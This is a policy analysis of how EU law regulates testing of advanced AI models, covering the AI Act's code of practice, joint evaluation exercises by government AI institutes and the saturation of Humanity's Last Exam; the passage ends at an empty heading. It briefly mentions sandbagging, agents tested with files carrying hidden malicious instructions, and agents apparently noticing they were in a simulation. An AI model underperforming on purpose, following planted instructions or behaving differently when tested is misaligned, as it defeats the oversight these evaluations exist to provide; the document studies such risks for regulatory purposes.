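The Commission changes a common specification through another implementing act, after consulting the Medical Device Coordination Group and a committee of member-state representatives. It revised the 2002 rules several times. The European Commission (2009) added requirements for tests that detect HIV antibodies and antigen together, a newer technology that can find infections earlier. In 2019 it again revised the requirements for these tests, along with those for genetic tests, because technology and clinical needs had changed.

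The next update shows how slow this can be. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) …/... of XXX amending Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107* (2024), a draft dated August 2024, would add tests for seven more infections, including malaria, dengue and Zika, and clarify or update some existing requirements.

One change concerns the p24 reagent, for which the 2022 regulation names a particular preparation by catalogue number. The annex to the draft (European Commission, 2024) replaces that preparation with a newer one and adds a reference panel, but keeps the limit of 2 international units. A change of reference material can therefore require amending the law even when the threshold stays the same.

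In July 2026, almost two years after the draft, the EU's law database still showed no amendment to the 2022 regulation. The draft gives manufacturers two years to adapt, during which they can follow the new rules voluntarily. If the Commission adopted it in December 2026, the new rules would become binding around January 2029, more than four years after the draft.

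## A code of practice in place of standards for general-purpose models

The main EU rule on testing the most capable AI models is a single clause, Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024). It requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. The clause is less specific than EU law on HIV tests, which fixes the specimens, procedure and pass mark. Providers have had to comply since August 2025, but no harmonised standard explains how, so the Act lets them rely on a code of practice in the meantime.

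### What "standardised" can mean without a standard

The word "standardised" best fits a protocol that several laboratories share, although the Act does not name one. A narrower reading, which accepts only protocols from a recognised standards organisation, is unconvincing because the Act uses the defined term "harmonised standard" when it means one, and the legislators applied the duty before any such standard existed. A company could also call its own procedure standardised if it writes the procedure down and applies it unchanged to every model, but its successive models would then be comparable only with each other.

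M/613, the request for the high-risk standards, ties "state of the art" to accepted good practice, whereas the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) defines it as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". A test that every laboratory has adopted would meet M/613's definition but might not meet the code's.

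The code mostly favours new methods over shared ones. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter, which contains no common set of tests. The chapter mentions technical evaluation standards only as one possible way to show that results are reproducible. Each provider designs its own protocol and documents it for the AI Office. This is a workable way to apply Article 55(1)(a) for now, but it relies on a loose reading of the word "standardised" in that article.

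### What signatories and non-signatories must show

Article 55(2) lets providers of models with systemic risk rely on a code of practice "until a harmonised standard is published". Article 53(4) contains the same rule for the documentation and copyright duties of all general-purpose model providers. Under both provisions, only compliance with a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity. A provider that uses neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

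| Route | What the provider must show | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cited harmonised standard (none exists) | That it conforms to the standard | The Commission must rebut a presumption of conformity |
| Code of practice | That it has kept the code's commitments | Evidence of compliance, but no presumption |
| Neither | That its own methods fulfil each duty | The provider must persuade the Commission that they are adequate |

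A signatory shows adherence mainly by sending the AI Office two kinds of document. Its Framework describes how it manages systemic risks in general, and a Model Report explains why the risks of a particular model are acceptable. Under the code, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the Commission could find that a company kept every commitment but still breached Article 55.

Signing nevertheless has practical value. A signatory knows which evidence the AI Office expects. A non-signatory has to work this out itself and explain why its methods are adequate for its model, even if it copies them from the code. The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

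A company can sign part of the code. According to extracts from the Commission's website on ai-for-less-suffering.pages.dev, the signatories include Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. xAI therefore has to show compliance with its transparency and copyright duties by other means.

These distinctions have mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules. Mätzler (2026), in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August.

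The phrase "until a harmonised standard is published" could leave a gap. CEN and CENELEC publish a standard before the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. If the code lost its role on publication, providers would have neither the code nor a presumption of conformity until the standard is cited. It makes more sense to read "published" as "cited in the Official Journal". The Act also does not explain what happens if a standard covers only one duty, such as incident reporting. Providers would presumably keep relying on the code for the rest.

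### What the code prescribes for evaluations

The code provides for two levels of testing. Throughout a model's life, signatories run lighter evaluations, which can be automated, at trigger points they choose, such as a certain amount of training computation. Before putting the model on the market, they must complete a full assessment, with evaluations that must follow the stricter rules in Appendix 3. The full assessment covers at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

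Evaluations need internal validity, meaning accurate results within the test setting, and external validity, meaning results that are a good guide to behaviour outside it. They must also be reproducible, so that another team with the same data, code and conditions gets consistent results. The code of practice lists ways to show these qualities, including large enough samples, repeated runs and keeping test questions out of the training data, but only as examples.

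Sample size can change what a result means. Suppose a provider tests its model on 20 tasks in designing a cyberattack and the model fails them all. By the formula for the HIV test, its true success rate on similar tasks could still be as high as 14%. The code leaves it to the provider to argue that 20 tasks are enough.

Reproducibility is also difficult when a test contains dangerous information. A laboratory cannot publish questions about making a pathogen so that others can repeat the test. The code of practice therefore accepts the secure release of data, code and methods to the AI Office as one way to show reproducibility. The AI Office can then check a result, but competitors and academics may be unable to.

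A model may fail a test because the testers gave it poor instructions or too little time. To reduce this problem, signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. They must also minimise the risk of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly. The code mentions better prompts, further training, added tools and more computation during the test. At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation abilities of likely misusers and the conditions in which ordinary customers will use the model.

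The code does not specify how many attempts the model gets. If a model solves a certain kind of task 10% of the time, and each attempt is independent, the probability of at least one success is:

- 10% with one attempt
- 41% with five attempts
- over 99% with fifty attempts

If the company has decided that the risk becomes serious at 30%, the number of attempts determines whether the model reaches that level. The right number depends on the attacker, who can keep trying if each answer is easy to check but not if checking it requires a laboratory experiment.

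The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the practices of eight AI companies with this part of the code. For example, it reports flexible limits on how long the model can work in cyber tests and five attempts per task in some weapons tests. Such choices can be reasonable, but they make it hard to compare companies' scores.

The code is more specific about people who might steal a model than about people who might misuse it. Its glossary describes outside attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. It contains no such profile for misuse, so one provider could assume a lone amateur when testing its model, while another assumes a well-funded group. A shared set of profiles would make the rule on eliciting model capabilities much easier to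 enforce.

**Evaluators and their resources.** A testing team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. The code's suggested indicators of this expertise are a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, having designed a recognised evaluation method, or three years' work in the field. The team must also have adequate access to the model, which can include its internal calculations, its written reasoning and a version with few safety restrictions. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but this is not an absolute minimum. The code does not define how much access or computing power is adequate.

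Signatories must also have qualified outside evaluators test the model. The evaluators must not depend on the signatory financially, operationally or through its management, and the signatory must not store or analyse their test data without permission. The code does not explain when payment for a test becomes financial dependence. An evaluator that earns most of its income from one signatory looks dependent, but so few companies build these models that many specialist evaluators could be in this position.

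One of the two exceptions covers a company that searches early and still cannot find a qualified evaluator. The company may proceed without one, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. A public call open for 20 business days is an example of an adequate search.

The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the company must know of nothing else that materially increases the risk. A model released before the code appeared can serve as the reference if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes the exempt model as "already proven comparably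 safe", a stronger condition than the code imposes. A model that clearly outperforms its predecessors should not qualify, so the exception mainly helps smaller models.

The Model Report must contain all evaluation results relevant to the risks and explain the tasks, scoring and elicitation. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. The samples let the AI Office look for errors, such as a correct answer that the scoring software rejected, but five samples can easily miss them. If a software fault spoiled 5% of the runs, five random samples would include a spoiled one only about 23% of the time.

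| Subject | What the code prescribes | What it leaves to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | State-of-the-art methods suited to the risk, including open-ended testing | Which tasks and benchmarks to use |
| Validity and reproducibility | Evaluations must have both internal and external validity and be reproducible | Sample size, number of runs and statistical methods |
| Elicitation | Matching likely misusers and expected use | Who the misusers are; attempts, tools and computing budget |
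| Evaluators | Technical and subject expertise; adequate access, time and resources | How much is adequate |
| Independent testing | Outside evaluators, with two exceptions | Choice of evaluator; initial judgement on whether an exception applies |
| Reporting | All relevant results, methods and at least five random samples per evaluation | How to present the results |
| Acceptable risk | Measurable risk tiers and a safety margin | Where each tier begins and how large the margin is |

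CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter in July 2025 as a minimum standard of practice that might shape expectations worldwide. The chapter sets a minimum for how carefully a company tests and what it reports, but none of the figures in its evaluation rules is about a model's performance. A company must stop or add safeguards if it finds the risk unacceptable, though it writes its own criteria for what is unacceptable, as it would under the draft standard on risk management for high-risk systems.

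### How the 2026 amendment changed Article 56

Article 56 governs codes of practice. An amendment of July 2026 rewrote the article's sixth paragraph, which covers how the authorities assess a code. The original article gave a larger role to the Board, a body of member-state representatives, and included a power to formally approve codes.

| Matter | Original Article 56(6) | Amended Article 56(6) |
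|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the code | AI Office and Board | Commission and Board |
| Assessing whether it covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 | AI Office and Board | Commission, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion |
| Publishing the assessment | AI Office and Board | Commission |
| Formal approval | The Commission could approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" in the EU | No such power |

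Replacing the AI Office with the Commission changes little, because the AI Office is part of the Commission. The Board lost more influence, because it used to assess the code jointly with the AI Office and now gives an opinion that the Commission must consider but need not follow. Member states also lost the committee vote that formal approval would have required.

The legislators considered formal approval unnecessary because a code has limited legal effect. The Act had never defined the "general validity" that approval would have given a code. Approval might have turned a document signed by some companies into a reference for the whole industry, but providers that followed it would still have had no presumption of conformity.

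Article 55(2) still requires providers that do not adhere to an "approved" code to show alternative means of compliance, although the Act no longer has an approval procedure. A recital of the amendment states that providers should be able to rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but it cites Article 54(2), on authorised representatives, apparently by mistake for Article 55(2). The intention is clear enough that a signatory is unlikely to lose its protection because of these drafting flaws.

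The amendment did not change Article 56(9), which lets the Commission issue common rules if the code is missing or inadequate. The August 2025 deadline applies only to a missing code, so the Commission could apparently still issue such rules if a later review found that the July 2025 code had fallen behind the technology. That would require a vote by a committee of member state representatives, whereas the Commission can endorse a company-friendly code without one.

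### The missing standardisation request

Under the Act, the Commission is meant to request standards for general-purpose models at some point. Article 40(2) requires it to issue requests "without undue delay" for the high-risk requirements and, "as applicable", for the duties of model providers. "As applicable" probably gives the Commission some freedom over timing. The 2026 amendment added a duty to request further documents, but this duty does not cover general-purpose models.

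According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission had still not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models by late October 2026, which also rules out common specifications under Article 41. In its published answers on standards, the Commission describes codes of practice and harmonised standards as similar practical tools, except that only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity.

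The delay in preparing standards for general-purpose models is deliberate. *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission wanted to test the code of practice first and use the experience to prepare standards. As a result, companies might have no legal certainty until at least 2030.

Some of the Commission's work could feed into a future standardisation request. The AI Office held a workshop on who should count as a qualified, independent evaluator and published the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. It sought experts for another workshop, on evaluating models with systemic risk, through the European Commission's *Call for participants*. The code's signatories have also formed a task force, which the AI Office chairs, to apply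 the code consistently. If its members agreed on common test settings, a standards committee would have an established practice to write down.

The Commission is also developing guidance on what the code means. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, one of the interpretive reports it published in October 2026, covers Commitment 8, on who within a company is responsible for systemic risk. The report examines four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. It uses the methods lawyers apply to EU legislation, draws on practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with recommendations and a checklist.

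That report will help a company organise its risk management, but it will not help the company decide how many attempts to give a model in a cyber test. The high-risk standards developed in a similar way, with the quality management standard finished first. Similar reports on Appendix 3 would help more with Article 55(1)(a), for example by explaining what counts as adequate access or who the relevant misusers are.

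### Whether to request standards now

Standardisation is slow, which is a good reason to start soon. If a standard for general-purpose models took as long as the quality management standard, a request made in January 2027 would lead to a cited standard in about May 2030, which agrees with Bertuzzi's estimate. If it took six years, the average for standards, it would arrive in 2033. Waiting for the science to settle before making the request would delay the standard further.

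Providers would also benefit from knowing how much elicitation is enough. A company can follow the code in good faith and still learn during an investigation that the AI Office considers its elicitation too weak. With a standard, companies that complied would have a presumption of conformity, and the AI Office would get results that are easier to compare. Their competitors and customers could also help draft the standard through the national standards bodies.

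The presumption of conformity is also the best reason to wait before adopting standards, because it would protect a provider that passed a weak test. Fixed tests can lose their value within a year or two, far less time than it takes to write a standard. Suppose a standard prescribed one attempt per task, and testers later found that most models became dangerous with fifty. The Commission would have to rebut the presumption or restrict the citation, and until then providers could defend the outdated result. Under the code, which requires methods at the forefront of research, the AI Office can object without first rebutting a presumption.

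There are also practical objections to a second request. It would need JTC 21's scarce experts while the high-risk standards are still late. The committee would also depend heavily on the few firms it was writing rules for, because they employ many of the people who know most about testing the largest models.

A standard may also be less necessary when there are so few providers. In a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the chairs who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter say they assumed only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. The AI Office can question that many companies individually, but national authorities could not do the same with thousands of sellers of hiring software. The chairs also want the AI Office to keep adding guidance to the code as the technology develops. Guidance is quicker to change than a standard, though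 it gives providers less legal certainty. The case for doing without a standard weakens if the number of providers grows, and the chairs warned that the Act's threshold, based on the computation used to train a model, might soon stop singling out the most advanced models.

The Commission could ask now for a partial standard that covers only how to report evaluations: the number of attempts, the tools and computing budget, the statistical uncertainty and the evaluator's financial links to the company. These details remain useful when the tests change, and the code already requires many of them in less precise form. The choice of tasks and the level of acceptable risk could stay in the code and its guidance for longer.

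Such a standard would need a narrow Annex ZA. If the annex listed all of Article 55(1)(a) as covered, a provider could run an easy test, report it perfectly and be presumed to have evaluated its model properly.

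## Joint testing by government AI institutes

Article 55(1)(a) presupposes that different laboratories can evaluate a model using a shared protocol and get comparable results. A network of government AI institutes began testing that assumption in late 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU (represented by the AI Office), France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

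A testing standard can specify the test items, the procedure and the report. The test items are the questions or tasks the model receives. The procedure is everything between the item and the score, including the prompt, the model's settings and tools, the number of attempts and the grading. The report is what the tester discloses afterwards. Laboratories can share one of these without the others, for example by using the same maths questions but giving the model different instructions.

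The network's exercises between November 2024 and July 2025 tried all three. The models they tested are now old, so the scores matter less than the reasons testers disagreed.

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Multilingual exercise, February 2025 | Agent exercise, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the tests | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, with some reruns by Japan and Australia; UK for cybersecurity | Singapore for fraud and data leaks; UK, EU AI Office and Australia for cybersecurity |
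| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Two anonymised models in each strand |
| Tasks | School maths, reading comprehension, general knowledge | Harmful requests; hacking puzzles | 156 fraud and leak tasks per language; 119 hacking puzzles |
| Languages | English; fourteen languages in one test | Ten | Nine for fraud and leaks |
| Scoring | Comparison with known answers | Automated grader and human reviewers | Two automated graders and human reviewers; for the puzzles, whether the agent found the solution |

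### Three laboratories and one set of maths questions

The pilot offers the most direct comparison between laboratories. The US, UK and Singapore institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. All three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the US and Singapore used the same examples. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that the three institutes' scores still differed by more than 5 percentage points.

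The teams then shared their code and read the model's answers together. They found two causes, neither related to mathematical ability: the software that extracted the final answer from the model's text, and the limit on the text's length. After the correction, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the US score of 96.4%. The UK's score was 94.8%.

The institutes called these results aligned, which is fair for a pilot but too generous for a legal test. If a standard had required 95%, the model would have passed the US and Singapore tests and failed the UK test. The remaining gap between the US and the UK is about 21 of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. All three institutes used the same problems, so an unlucky selection of questions cannot explain the gap.

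The gap was larger on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes questions the text does not answer, to see whether the model invents an answer. The test's F1 score balances how much of the expected answer the model gives against how much else it adds.

| Institute | Prompting | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| UK | No examples, basic instructions | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four examples, basic instructions | 77.5 |
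| US | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

The US team had deliberately spent longer on its prompt, and the model did better, so this time there was no mistake to correct. The UK figure may be a better guide to what a casual user gets, and the US figure to what the model can do. The code of practice calls for strong elicitation when testing for dangerous abilities, which favours the US approach. But if a laboratory tunes its prompts heavily, others cannot repeat the result unless it shares those prompts.

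### Translated questions and automated graders

In the multilingual exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers judged on average 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's.

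Translation sometimes changed what a prompt tested. One English prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a neutral word for "copy", which made the request more innocent. Differences in national law can have the same effect. The Canadian reviewer noted that T. S. Eliot's poems have been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a prompt meant to elicit copyright infringement did not do so there.

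Human reviewers checked an automated grader, a separate language model that judged each answer. They disagreed with it on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. In the most common kind of disagreement, the tested model had given a warning followed by harmful advice, and the grader had treated the warning as sufficient.

An overall disagreement rate can hide how serious this is. The Japanese institute published a full comparison for 400 answers from each model:

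| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that humans found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, answers the grader also rejected | 41 | 11 |
| Agreement on whether answers were acceptable | 90% | 95% |

The grader never rejected an answer that the humans accepted, so it agreed with them 90% to 95% of the time. But it missed about half of the first model's unacceptable answers and almost two-thirds of the second's. Two laboratories using this grader could therefore report nearly identical failure rates that were both far too low.

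Human reviewers are also an imperfect reference. The English and French reviewers disagreed on whether the details in similar answers about disabling copyright protection were usable. A Korean reviewer graded the same answer twice and reached different conclusions. A standard could reduce such differences by including worked examples of borderline cases, but it would have to define what counts as harmful help.

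In the cybersecurity part of the same exercise, the UK gave Mistral Large ten attempts at each task in two sets of tests. This time the members agreed on the prompts beforehand and used one testing program, Inspect. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this made the review faster than in the pilot, because the teams did not first have to work out how their methods differed.

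### Agents and their settings

Two laboratories can differ in more ways when they test an AI agent, because an agent uses tools and takes a series of steps. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's largest exercise so far, which tested agents. The US did not take part, although the hacking tests used software from its institute.

In the strand on fraud and data leaks, the agents received simulated tools and tasks such as finding a fake passport. Some tasks were harmless but led the agent to a file with hidden malicious instructions. The two agents behaved acceptably in about 46% and 23% of tasks on average. The better automated grader disagreed with human reviewers 15% to 36% of the time, depending on the language, and the other disagreed 23% to 41% of the time. Disagreement was more frequent than in the multilingual exercise, plausibly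 because a long record of actions is harder to grade than a single answer, although the two exercises also used different models and tasks.

The pass rate also depended on competence as well as safety. An agent failed a harmless task if it could not operate the tools. In Farsi, the agents often began a harmful task but completed only part of it, and they were less likely to follow hidden instructions than in English. The Canadian team attributed this to weak ability in Farsi, not to better safeguards, and expected the models to become less safe as their Farsi improved. The French team concluded that a single pass rate across such different tasks is extremely difficult to interpret.

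The cybersecurity strand studied how test settings affect results. The UK, the AI Office and Australia tested two open models on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking puzzles, and Intercode, a set of 79 mostly easier ones. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that its staff ran some of the tests. The baseline was ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The laboratories then changed one setting at a time.

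| Setting | Effect on the two models, E and F |
|---|---|
| Temperature, which controls randomness | On Intercode, Model E's average score fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest setting; Model F's changed little |
| Token budget | Doubling it brought almost no extra successes |
| Number of attempts | The score became more certain up to about five attempts, with little gain after that |
| Prompt wording | No significant effect |
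| Removing one tool | No significant effect; the agents usually found a workaround |

Prescribing the same temperature for every model may not be enough to make tests uniform. Model F had two other settings that limited its choice of words, so a high temperature affected it less. A protocol that set the temperature to 1.0 for every model would therefore have very different effects across models. Accurate reporting also matters, because the exercise's list of key findings mistakenly attributes the decline to Model F.

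The finding on token budgets is unlikely to hold for current models. Model E reached its limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts but mostly wasted the extra tokens by repeating itself. A more capable agent might use them to solve the task. The network's later guidance cites research by the UK institute in which larger budgets raised success rates on cyber tasks. The advice that still applies is to increase the budget until the score stops rising, and to repeat this for each model.

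Laboratories can get different results by chance alone. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks in some attempts but not in others. If a laboratory ran every task once, those 45 tasks could give its score a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. The difference between two laboratories with identical procedures would then have a standard deviation of up to 6 points. With ten independent attempts per task, that standard deviation falls to about 2 points. A standard therefore needs to specify the number of attempts per task, or no one can tell whether two results really conflict.

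The published analysis compares models and settings rather than laboratories, so it identifies what could make two teams disagree but does not measure how closely these three teams agreed. In a better experiment, each laboratory would run the full protocol several times without seeing the others' results. Variation within each laboratory would show the effect of chance, and any additional variation between laboratories would show differences in procedure.

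### What the published protocols fix

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science turned some of these lessons into its first guidance, *Best Practice* (2026). It covers automated tests of language models and is for outside evaluators who use existing test sets. The guidance is voluntary and gives no presumption of conformity, though it refers to the validity and reproducibility requirements in the EU code of practice.

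The guidance leaves the choice of test items to the evaluator, who must first define what to measure and then find a suitable benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring method). Grading should be the same for every model, while prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do. This is a sensible answer to the SQuAD problem, but it means two laboratories can both follow the guidance and still get different scores.

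Evaluators should also keep the data for improving prompts separate from the data for the final score. As a starting point, the guidance suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation, plus a few for initial exploration. A small test such as Cybench would then have only 8 to 12 tasks left for the final score. If a model failed all eight at the first attempt, its true success rate on similar tasks could still be as high as 31%. The guidance does note that the absolute number of items matters more than the percentages.

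The guidance is most specific about records. Evaluators should keep complete logs and note the model version, the company hosting it, the prompts, the settings and whether safeguards were on. They should also report statistical uncertainty and explain how they combined several attempts into one score. The guidance does not prescribe a temperature, token budget or number of attempts.

It also excludes much of what matters most for systemic risk, including agent tests, attacks on a model's safeguards and studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task. Nor does it cover how to interpret results. For agents, it refers readers to other documents, including an example protocol from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The network plans to work on agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions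 in AI measurement* (2026).

The guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a document on automated benchmarks from the US standards agency. It was written by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US member of the network. NIST took comments on the draft until 31 March 2026, and in July the network's guidance still linked to that draft. NIST AI 800-2 covers how to choose a benchmark, run the test, and analyse and report the results. ExecutiveGov reports that, according to the draft, automated benchmarks work best for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time. Many tests of dangerous abilities use tasks that have none of these properties. Like the network's guidance, NIST AI 800-2 offers voluntary practices and does not supply a common set of test items.

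The two documents overlap because CAISI contributed to both. It hosted the network's members in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST (2026) said that the preliminary consensus there reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, including the draft.

ISO and IEC have a broader series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119. One part, a technical specification, outlines how to apply established software-testing methods to AI systems. The series also includes work on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. The series standardises general procedure and vocabulary, so a laboratory would still have to choose its own hacking tasks, prompts and token budget. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the series gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

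| | Test items | Procedure | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network guidance, published July 2026 | Evaluator chooses existing benchmarks | Uniform grading; prompts and settings can vary | Detailed list of settings and records |
| NIST AI 800-2, draft | Evaluator chooses a benchmark to fit a stated objective | Recommended practices for running tests | Recommended practices for analysis and reporting |
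| ISO/IEC 42119 series | No common set for dangerous abilities | General testing methods | Not specific to the network's type of evaluation |

Governments are also writing protocols for particular risks. In August, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced US models. Other laboratories can learn from such tests only if they can see the methods and results. But in November, *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (NetNewsLedger, 2026) reported that a US testing centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing reports.

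Publishing everything would be unsafe because some tests contain dangerous information. The Canadian institute addresses this problem in *What information should AI evaluators share?* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada). According to the UK institute's summary, it proposes being as open as possible about a test's purpose and method but withholding dangerous datasets and successful techniques for bypassing safeguards. Regulators could still exchange the withheld material with each other.

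### What agreement between laboratories establishes

If several laboratories follow the same protocol and get the same score, the test is reproducible in the code of practice's sense. With a reproducible test, the AI Office could rerun a provider's evaluation and treat a large difference in scores as a reason to investigate. The pilot suggests that such checks work, since Singapore might not have noticed that its maths score was low without two other scores to compare it with.

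Comparing results cannot reveal a fault that all the laboratories share. In one Intercode task, the agents had to download a file, but the test environment could not reach the website, so both models failed all ten attempts. Any laboratory using the same environment would also have recorded zero, and this agreement would not have been evidence about the models' hacking ability. In another task, the instructions gave the wrong file name, which directly caused four of the ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues found signs of such technical problems in the records of 13% of Model E's failed Intercode attempts and 40% of Model F's.

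Repeatable results also don't show that a test measures real danger. A hacking puzzle has a known solution and usually no defender, while an attacker in a company's network may have to avoid detection for weeks. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* argues that tests must reflect a system's purpose and real user interactions. This is difficult when the real use would be a crime. Some agents in the fraud tests also appeared to notice that they were in a simulation.

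Agreement on a low score is especially weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If all three institutes had used the UK's simple prompt in the SQuAD test, they would probably have agreed on a score of about 73, without learning that the model could reach almost 83. A protocol for Article 55(1)(a) could avoid this by requiring two results. Each laboratory would first run the test with the same prompts and settings, so that others could check its work. It would then try to get the highest score it could and report how much effort that took. The AI Office could use the first result to compare laboratories and the second to judge the model.

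## Fixed tests and fast-changing models: Humanity's Last Exam

A test's questions can become too easy a year after laboratories agree on how to run it. This happened quickly to Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of difficult academic questions for AI models. In early 2025 the best model answered about 8% of the full set correctly. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the US company Anthropic, scored 74.2% with tools. By then a company that compares models had replaced HLE with a newer version.

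HLE measures knowledge and reasoning, not danger, so a provider could not meet Article 55(1)(a) with it alone. But its well-documented history is useful for judging whether a European standard could contain a fixed test of the most capable models.

### How the exam was built

The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, created HLE because older benchmarks were saturated. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so high that the results no longer distinguish between them. On MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, the leading models already scored above 90%.

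Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected questions from nearly 1,000 experts for *Humanity's Last Exam*. Each question needed a short, checkable answer. Contributors first tried their questions on several leading models, and only questions that the models failed went to human reviewers. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions. The organisers barred questions about weapons. They also kept some questions private so that they could later check whether models had merely learned the public ones.

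The filter excluded questions that the leading models of 2024 could answer. This made the exam hard, but it also lowered the first scores, so 8% understates how much comparable expert knowledge those models had.

The question set also kept changing. It had 3,000 questions at its release on 23 January 2025, according to Phan and colleagues. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* describes a version with 2,700, and the final set has 2,500. Scale AI used models with web search to find questions whose answers were easy to look up, checked these by hand, and replaced some of them from a backup pool. The corrections were sensible, but a legal standard with a pass mark would have to specify the version.

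### Why 8% and 74.2% are not strictly comparable

The early figure is OpenAI's o1 score of 8.0% on the full set. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini scored higher, at 8.5% and 13.4%, but only on the questions without images. The later figure comes from Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, which gives the model's result with tools and at its highest effort setting.

Tools explain only a small part of the rise. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search, code execution and other aids, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of an Anthropic model card. The grader also differed from the one in the original paper. Even so, the score without tools is about seven times o1's, which shows real progress.

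An eight-point difference could, however, decide whether a model meets a legal threshold. If a standard required extra safeguards for any model that scored at least 60%, Claude Mythos Preview would need them if tested with tools, but not if tested without tools.

### HLE-Diamond and errors in the answer key

Questions at the limit of human knowledge are hard to check, and some of HLE's answers are wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) examined each item's question, official answer and explanation separately. Among the items it classed as problematic, most questions were sound, but only about half the answers were fully valid, and invalid explanations outnumbered valid ones. These proportions do not apply to HLE as a whole.

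Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly would score only about 95%, and up to a fifth of Claude Fable 5.2's apparent errors could be mistakes in the key.

HLE-Diamond, from the same two organisations, is a refined version with 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models and combines the results in an index, replaced the original with it on 27 October. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists HLE as a legacy evaluation.

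HLE-Diamond was probably meant more to clean up the questions than to make the exam harder. Claude Opus 5.5 leads it with 68%, and Anthropic lists the model at 67.7% on the original exam with tools. GPT-6 Astra scored 64% on HLE-Diamond and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 60%, but Anthropic's list for the original exam has Claude Fable 5.1 ahead, by 65.6% to 57.2%. Different organisations published these figures, so the questions or the test settings could explain the change in order.

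The smaller set also gives less precise scores. A score of 68% has a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points with 2,500 questions and about 2.9 points with 1,000.

### Measured against the timetable of a standard

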